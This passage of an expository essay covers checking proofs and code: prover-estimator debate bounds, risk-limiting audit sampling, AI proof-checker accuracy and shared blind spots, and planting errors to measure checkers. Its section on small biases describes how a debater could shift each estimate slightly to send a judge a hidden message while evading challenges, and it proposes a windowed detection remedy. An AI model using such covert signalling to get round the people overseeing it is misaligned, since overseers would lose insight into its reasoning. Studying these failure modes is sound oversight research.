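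However, a cautious estimator can also defeat honest arguments that depend on every claim. An honest prover needs a *stable* argument to win. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every ε, random errors that change each claim with probability at most ε change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε, even if the errors are coordinated. This ρ equals the fractional block sensitivity. If one of 1,000 lemmas is chosen at random and made false, each lemma changes with probability 1/1,000, but the theorem is always invalidated, so ρ is 1,000. For the 60 supporting studies out of 90, ρ is 4.

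Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about a debate with d levels of splitting.

- *Completeness*: if the prover knows the right answers to all the claims and its argument is ρ-stable, it can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.
- *Soundness*: for any prover, some estimator can hold the prover's average earnings to at most (the share of questions it answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η, where η can be as small as desired.

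Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest prover lose the debate, but it doesn't let a dishonest one win on average. The estimator needs more computing power as η shrinks, but no more than a known multiple of the prover's. That multiple grows very quickly with the number of claims in each split, so the splits have to be small.

Small splits don't help with the 1,000-lemma proof. If the prover repeatedly cuts it in half, each split has a ρ of 2, and it takes ten levels to reach single lemmas. An honest prover's guaranteed reward is then 1/2¹¹, or 1 in 2,048, which leaves almost no difference in reward between honesty and dishonesty. Barnes noted, in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), an overview of the first version, that the stability condition rules out proofs that need every step to be correct.

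The first version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, which undermined the main result. Three other researchers found the problem, corrected the definition and joined the paper as authors. Brown-Cohen and Irving had argued that enough independent evidence for the basic claims would make an argument stable. Under the corrected definition, which allows coordinated errors, such evidence doesn't help when the conclusion needs every claim, just as second proofs didn't help the 1,000 lemmas.

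### What a stable argument looks like for code

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a *pull request*, a proposed change to a codebase that other programmers review before accepting it. In an ordinary debate, the attacker might say that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The programmer who wrote the change traces the calculation, the attacker disputes what one library function does, and the programmer quotes the library's documentation. The attacker replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. A person can settle the dispute by checking which version the live system runs, without reading the rest of the change.

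That works only if the attacker can find a bug. In a prover-estimator debate, the author instead has to provide enough tests to make the change convincing as a whole, even if the estimator has doubts about each test. Suppose the author puts all the logic in one giant function, so that bugs are likely but hard to locate. The estimator can then give the author's claims low probabilities. The author can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable, so the change isn't approved.

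The result describes incentives across many questions, so winning one debate doesn't certify a particular change. Li and colleagues have since proposed a protocol with a guarantee for each question. The opponent calculates ρ for every split and wins immediately if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise the opponent draws one claim, using the best probabilities, and the debate continues on that claim. If the limit is ρ and there are d levels, a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, however the prover plays. With 99 claims per split, three levels and a limit of 4, that is at least 1 in 64. If a single flaw could only be found by drawing at random from all the bottom-level claims, the chance would be 1 in 970,299. Repeating the debate 191 times would raise the chance of catching a false answer to at least 95%. No protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can improve on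 the 1/ρᵈ guarantee by more than a constant factor.

It is unclear whether AI models would learn to debate this way. Guan and Hou (*When Debate Fails*, 2026) trained small language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in prover-estimator debates about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. The prover's smaller claims were often barely related to the original one. Guan and Hou don't think this refutes the theory, and they didn't test obfuscated arguments directly. Their models were far weaker than current ones.

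### Small biases that add up

Some steps are judgements of degree, such as an estimate of how likely a bridge is to be unsafe, and reviewers accept an estimate if it is close enough to their own. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that checking such estimates one at a time can miss a pattern, because a debater can move every estimate slightly in the same direction to send the judge a hidden message. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for instance, the debater's choice of evidence could also hint that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

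If each shift is less than an eighth of the difference that triggers a challenge, the debater wins about as often as an honest one. But the information the debater can leak grows in proportion to the number of steps, and with enough steps the judge could work out the whole message.

The proposed remedy is to average the signed differences over a window of recent steps, so that accidental errors mostly cancel while a consistent bias remains. A window of 400 steps detects a bias of a tenth of the challenge limit, but this method requires more checks from the judge. The verdict in these debates is still correct, so the result concerns what else a correct argument can convey. It has little bearing on lemmas that are simply true or false, but reviewers who accept approximate answers should record the direction of each discrepancy as well as its size.

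### Combining the methods

Many works contain both kinds of claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical claims and debate only the less precise ones. For the lender's software, Lean could check that the interest function follows the formula in the loan contract. The debate would then cover questions such as whether customers understand the monthly statement. The author can offer many pieces of evidence on such questions, and the conclusion can still hold if a few of them are wrong.

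## How should checks be divided when parts differ in risk and checkers make mistakes?

The calculations so far account for how much harm an error could do but not how likely it is, and they assume that the checker never makes a mistake. Reviewers often know something about where errors are likely. For example, a lemma written last week is more likely to contain an error than one that fifty people have used. Whether reviewers should act on this depends on whether they want to remove as much harm as they can in the time they have or prove that little harm remains.

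### Removing the most expected harm

If a unit has a chance p of being wrong, would do harm w if it were, and takes c hours to check, then checking it removes p × w of expected harm. A reviewer who wants to remove the most harm ranks the units by

p × w / c

and works down the list until the time runs out. If the numbers are right, random choice can only replace a better check with a worse one. For this purpose, w should be the likely harm, which is closer to Birnbaum importance than to a criticality weight, because a criticality weight measures the worst case.

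Take five functions from the lender's software, with invented figures.

| Function | Harm if wrong | Estimated chance of error | Hours to check | Expected harm removed per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | $40,000 | 10% | 1 | $4,000 |
| Late fees | $20,000 | 15% | 1 | $3,000 |
| Interest | $40,000 | 5% | 2 | $1,000 |
| Statement layout | $20,000 | 2% | 1 | $400 |
| Day counter | $40,000 | 1% | 2 | $200 |

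A reviewer with four hours examines the account check, the late fees and the interest function. This removes $9,000 of the $9,800 in expected harm. But the reviewer doesn't examine the day counter, so the review won't reveal whether the 1% estimate is wrong.

A reviewer who doesn't trust the estimates can use the unit-by-unit rule from election audits instead. With a threshold of $40,000 and an average of four hours of checking, the rule checks each $40,000 function with probability 64% and each $20,000 function with probability 40%. Errors worth $40,000 or more must affect either a large function or both small ones. The reviewer skips both small ones with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so the chance of catching at least one error is at least 64% in either case.

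Under a mixed plan, the checker always reviews the account check and the late fees, which takes two hours, and tosses a coin to decide whether to spend the other two hours on the interest function or the day counter. The table compares the plans, first assuming the estimates are right and then assuming the day counter's real chance of error is 20%.

| Plan (four hours) | Expected harm left, estimates right | Expected harm left, day counter at 20% | Lowest chance of catching $40,000 of damage |
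|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | $800 | $8,400 | 0% |
| Random | $4,344 | $7,080 | 64% |
| Mixed | $1,600 | $5,400 | 50% |

The mixed plan prevents $800 less expected harm if the estimates are right, but $3,000 more if the day counter's estimate is badly wrong. With only five functions, a reviewer with two more hours would do better to check everything except one $20,000 function. That would guarantee that the remaining harm is below $40,000. Random choice is worthwhile in larger works.

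*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* applies a mixed plan to a stream of AI decisions. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold and spot-checks a random few of the rest. Suppose the expert spot-checks 5% of the rest and wants at most 10% of errors to escape. Each error found by a spot-check raises the threshold by 17 steps, because it represents about 20 errors among the confident decisions. Each error found below the threshold lowers it by a tenth of a step. The threshold settles when the expert finds 170 errors below it for each one found by a spot-check. At that point, 19 of every 190 errors escape. The guarantee is weak when errors are rare, so the method suits a busy stream of decisions better than a finished proof.

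### Joining predictions to a proof

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, by Shekhar and colleagues, shows how an auditor can use predictions of error and still prove a bound that doesn't depend on those predictions. The auditor wants to know the faulty share, the share of the total weight that is misstated. To be certain, the auditor should check the entries from largest to smallest and stop when the unchecked ones are too small to matter. In the running example, that means checking 981 of the 1,000 lemmas to be sure of losing fewer than 20 results. Accepting a 5% risk cuts this to about 205.

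The auditor draws one unit at a time from those not yet checked, choosing any probabilities that leave every unit some chance. Each draw gets a score,

Z = f × π / q,

where π is the unit's share of the total weight, q is the probability with which the auditor drew it, and f is the fraction of it that is wrong. For a lemma, f is 0 or 1. Suppose two units remain. One holds 3% of the weight and is correct, and the other holds 1% and is wrong. If the auditor gives them equal chances, Z is 2% half of the time and 0 otherwise. If the auditor draws by weight, Z is 4% a quarter of the time. Both average 1%, which is the faulty share still to be found. Dividing by q removes the bias that uneven drawing would otherwise cause.

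To turn the scores into a bound, the auditor imagines one gambler for each possible faulty share m. Each gambler starts with $1 and bets that m is the wrong value. Every draw multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(Z − μ),

where μ is the faulty share that would remain to be found if m were right, and λ is the stake, which the gambler sets before the draw. A positive stake is a bet that Z will exceed μ, and a negative stake is a bet that it will fall short. No stake may be large enough to leave the gambler in debt.

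If m is the true value, the game is fair, and the gambler's money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20 (Ville's inequality). The auditor rules out every m whose gambler reaches $20. Because the inequality covers every draw at once, the auditor can look at the result after each draw and stop at any time, which the fixed-size samples described earlier don't allow.

When a sample is clean, the betting method gives nearly the same bound as the older arithmetic. A gambler who bets as much as possible against m multiplies the money by 1/(1 − m) on the first clean draw, and by slightly more on later draws as the unchecked weight shrinks. Ignoring that small gain, $1 grows to $20 when (1 − m)ⁿ falls to 5%, which is the auditors' bound. But this gambler loses everything at the first completely false unit, so the paper uses smaller stakes that adjust to earlier results.

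The scores vary least if the auditor draws each unit in proportion to its weight times its actual error. In the two-unit example, an auditor who knew which unit was wrong would always draw it, and Z would be exactly 1%. Since nobody knows the actual errors, the auditor can use predicted errors instead. This works when every prediction is known to be close to the truth, say within 10%. But a lemma is either right or wrong, so predicting its error that accurately would mean already knowing whether it is right.

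When the accuracy of the predictions is unknown, Shekhar and colleagues draw units by weight alone and use the predictions afterwards to adjust the scores. They add to each score a multiple of the difference between the drawn unit's predicted error and the average prediction. This correction is zero on average, so it doesn't bias the result. The multiple depends on how well the predictions have matched the findings so far. If the two are unrelated, it shrinks towards zero and the predictions have little effect.

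In simulated ledgers, drawing by weight gave narrower bounds than drawing evenly, most clearly when a fifth of the transactions were large. Drawing evenly required checking every transaction unless the auditor also used the fact that unchecked entries can't be more than 100% wrong. The paper also reports a test on house sales in King County, Washington, which used recorded prices as weights and added invented errors. Drawing by weight again needed far fewer checks. The predictions reduced the number further, and the reduction was larger when their correlation with the errors was 0.82 than when it was 0.71.

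Predictions can't shorten the review of a proof that turns out to have no errors. Every score is then zero, so there is no variation for the predictions to explain, and Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's lower limit on the number of checks applies whatever the reviewer believes beforehand. Predictions help when errors are common enough to measure.

### Later methods

*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) deals with labels instead of money. Its main case is 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya that determine conservation payments. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species and raises the payment, while confusing two common species hardly matters. The diversity score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 with the labels experts had corrected.

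The ATLAS method predicts corrections from the checks made so far. It spreads some of its draws evenly across all records and puts the rest in groups whose corrections could change the score most. The table gives the median number of checks needed to measure the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points.

| Method | Kenyan wildlife | Photos (CIFAR-10N) | Names in text (CleanCoNLL) |
|---|---|---|---|
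| ATLAS, guided by predictions | 603 | 790 | 281 |
| ATLAS, drawing evenly | 814 | 980 | 293 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, predictions as a correction | 2,016 | 2,404 | 233 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, drawing by predicted error | over 5,000 | over 5,000 | 1,575 |

This test counts every label equally, so it compares ways of using predictions but doesn't test how to use weights. Sampling by predicted error did worst where the predictions were unreliable, because a wrong record with a low predicted error had almost no chance of being selected. On the text data, the correction method had the lowest median but did not finish within 5,000 checks in about a quarter of runs.

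*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also reports that when an AI model's uncertainty scores were poor, choosing cases by them gave less precise estimates than choosing evenly. Its remedy is to estimate how good the scores are and set the mix of score-based and even sampling accordingly. *CELEUS* (2026) and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) combine adaptive selection with bounds that hold whenever testing stops, to test AI models with fewer graded answers.

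Some reviewers prefer to follow hunches rather than fix probabilities for what they check. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that betting works here too, sometimes reaching a firm conclusion after 20 cases. Their auditor picks any group of cases where the system looks weak and bets that it fails on them. Winning the bets shows that the system has a weakness, but losing them certifies the system only if the auditor would eventually find any weakness that exists.

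### A checker who misses some errors by chance

All these bounds assume a perfect checker, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. Suppose instead that a checker who looks at a wrong lemma notices the error with probability s, independently each time. In the running example, each draw then finds a problem with probability of at least s/140 when the damage reaches the threshold, and the number of draws must satisfy

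(1 − s/140)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

| Chance of noticing an error | Draws needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 418 |
| 80% | 523 |
| 60% | 698 |
| 40% | 1,048 |

When checkers make mistakes, the number of checks grows by more than the number of draws. With a perfect checker, the 418 draws lead to only about 205 checks, because a lemma that is drawn again doesn't need a second check. A checker who notices 60% of errors has to check a lemma afresh each time it is drawn, since a single check would miss an error in a core lemma 40% of the time. The 698 draws therefore require 698 checks. Reducing each core lemma's weight from 100 to the threshold of 20, which made little difference before, now cuts the number to 498.

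False alarms add to the work. If the checker also rejects 5% of correct lemmas, 698 checks of a project with no errors produce about 35 alarms, and someone has to settle each one. If that person dismisses a tenth of the genuine alarms, the combined chance of noticing an error falls from 60% to 54%, and the number of checks needed rises to 776.

In a proof where one error is fatal, checking every lemma once with this checker misses a single error 40% of the time. Checking every lemma three times still misses it 6.4% of the time, so a 95% guarantee requires checking at least some lemmas a fourth time.

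### Errors that a checker always misses

Two checkers who each notice 60% of errors on average can miss errors in different ways. One might have a 60% chance of noticing any given error, while the other might always notice six kinds of error out of ten and never notice the other four.

| Checks of the same wrong lemma | Chance of missing, 60% for any error | Average chance of missing, some kinds never noticed |
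|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 40% |

With the second checker, more draws don't restore the bound. If all of a project's errors are of kinds that this checker never notices, the project passes whether we make 698 draws or 698,000. With this checker, the 5% limit covers only damage from errors that it can recognise.

Real checkers fall between these two. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) collected 83 papers with 91 errors that their authors had acknowledged. OpenAI's o3, the best model in the test, found 18.4% of the errors in one run and 37.8% across four runs. Four independent runs at 18.4% each would have found 56%.

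Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, got a starker result with a stronger model, GPT-5.5, on AI-written proofs of research problems. It found 54% of the errors that referees had identified, and running it again found almost no more. If its misses had been independent between runs, two runs would have found 79%.

Liu reports that twelve rounds of checking by three strong models found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. The checker OSVerify then found one. If each round had an independent 22% chance of finding the error, all twelve would have missed it only about 5% of the time. Liu chose the example, so it shows that such blind spots exist but not how common they are.

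### How accurate AI checkers are

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, asked six models to judge whether AI-written proofs of Olympiad-level problems were correct. The proofs came from three sets that human experts had graded. The models' *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of incorrect proofs rejected, ranged from 76.6% for the small Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

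They also asked each question three times and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. Smaller models were up to 25% less consistent than the largest. The instructions affected every model's results. Asking for a strict step-by-step review cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, because the model rejected many correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues found that some models accepted bad proofs because they repeated and agreed with the faulty reasoning, while others filled in the missing argument themselves and credited the proof with it. Using 12 different sets of instructions, one open model found the errors in 137 of 140 bad proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest single set. Repeating the same instructions often doesn't help this way. But the researchers had tuned the instructions on those 140 proofs, and the strict sets also rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. A less strict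 rule, which accepts a proof if 8 of 12 reviews do, raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1%.

University-level proofs are harder to judge. In *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 888 AI-written proofs. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but adequately explained the error in only 55.1%. It also rejected about a fifth of the valid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an AI checker's verdict kept changing, so these rates are probably worse than they would be on ordinary proofs. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

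Errors are harder still to find in whole research papers. Barkallah and colleagues gathered 100 mathematics papers whose authors later corrected 109 errors. Even after eight runs, GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the errors. It did better when it first rewrote each proof as separate blocks with stated assumptions and then checked one block at a time. This supports sampling lemmas one by one, if the checker also gets the statements that each lemma relies on.

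AI checkers also make mistakes in the other direction. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found that standard models rejected valid proofs over unstated but customary notation and accepted other proofs that contained false statements. The models made the same mistakes across repeated runs.

Having the checker write Lean removes some of this uncertainty. *KAPPA* (2026) describes AI agents that translate the results of statistics papers into Lean and try to prove them. In three papers whose authors had since corrected errors, the agents found every published error at the right step. A single agent using Lean also found these errors but missed other problems in the longest paper. The project has covered 42 results, too few to estimate how often it misses errors, and someone still has to judge whether each Lean statement matches the printed one.

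### How human reviewers compare

Human reviewers disagree too, at least about difficult proofs. First Proof, a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, had two or three mathematicians referee each of 39 AI-written solutions. Barkallah and colleagues dropped the solutions of one of the four AI systems because they had so many errors, then kept only those that every referee called essentially flawless or in need of major revision, which left 16. If each system submitted about ten solutions, the referees split or chose an intermediate verdict on roughly 13 of the remaining 29.

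People agree much more when the question is narrow. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), two people judged whether numbers in AI-written papers could be traced to their source. Their agreement was 0.89 in one comparison and 0.96 in another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 5.5's agreement with the human labels was only 0.55. But when the model and a strict matching program both accepted a claim, they were right 51 times out of 52.

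None of these tests shows how many errors human referees miss, because they treat the human verdict as the truth.

### When author and checker share mistakes

A checker's misses matter most when they match the author's mistakes, which can happen when the same AI model writes and reviews a proof. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for AI systems that do AI safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone.

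Training on human approval leaves in place the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Copies of one model share the same weights, training data and training methods, so their errors tend to coincide, and agreement among ten of them may be little better evidence than a single review.

Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about questions that have no clear test of correctness. They count proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment among the tasks experts can reliably judge, so for proofs and code, their argument applies most strongly to questions of meaning, such as whether a definition captures what its author intended.

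Shared mistakes also distort the measured accuracy of a checker. Suppose an AI author makes 1,000 slips, of which 900 are of kinds that a checker catches 95% of the time and 100 are of kinds it never notices. If the author runs this checker on the draft and repairs the 855 slips it finds, 45 slips of the noticeable kinds and 100 of the others remain. When the reviewer runs the same checker again, it catches about 43 of these 145, or about 30%. Reviewers who had measured its accuracy on raw drafts would expect it to catch about 86%.

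### Planting errors to measure a checker

Reviewers can partly address this worry by planting known errors in some units, without telling the checker which, and counting how many it finds. Programmers evaluate their test suites in a similar way, using mutation testing.

Suppose a checker finds 36 of 60 planted errors. The best estimate of its catch rate is 60%, but with so few trials the reviewers can claim only that the rate is at least 46.5%, with a 2.5% risk of being wrong. If they allow another 2.5% risk for the sample itself, for a total of 5%, the running example needs about 1,110 draws instead of 698. Planting more errors would reduce the number of draws.

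This calculation becomes less reliable the more planted errors differ from real ones. A flipped sign is easy to plant and probably easier to notice than a subtle misuse of a theorem. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) asked AI models to insert flaws into some of their solutions, then had people review the flaws and sometimes rewrite them. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) avoided artificial errors by having experts review AI-written proofs until they had 50 correct and 50 incorrect ones, then used those proofs to design the instructions for its AI checker. A checker tuned on one set of errors will usually do better on that set than on new ones, so reviewers need a separate set for the final measurement.

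Someone also has to confirm that each planted error is an error, since a lemma with a changed inequality may still be true. An average detection rate can hide a kind of error that the checker always misses, so the reviewers should plant several kinds and report the rate for each. If the author has already used the same checker, the reviewers should plant errors that it missed in a trial run, because those resemble the errors that remain in the work.

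The hardest kind of error to plant is one that nobody has thought of. Somebody eventually found even the natural errors in Barkallah and colleagues' 100 papers, so a checker that finds all of them could still miss errors that everyone has missed so far.
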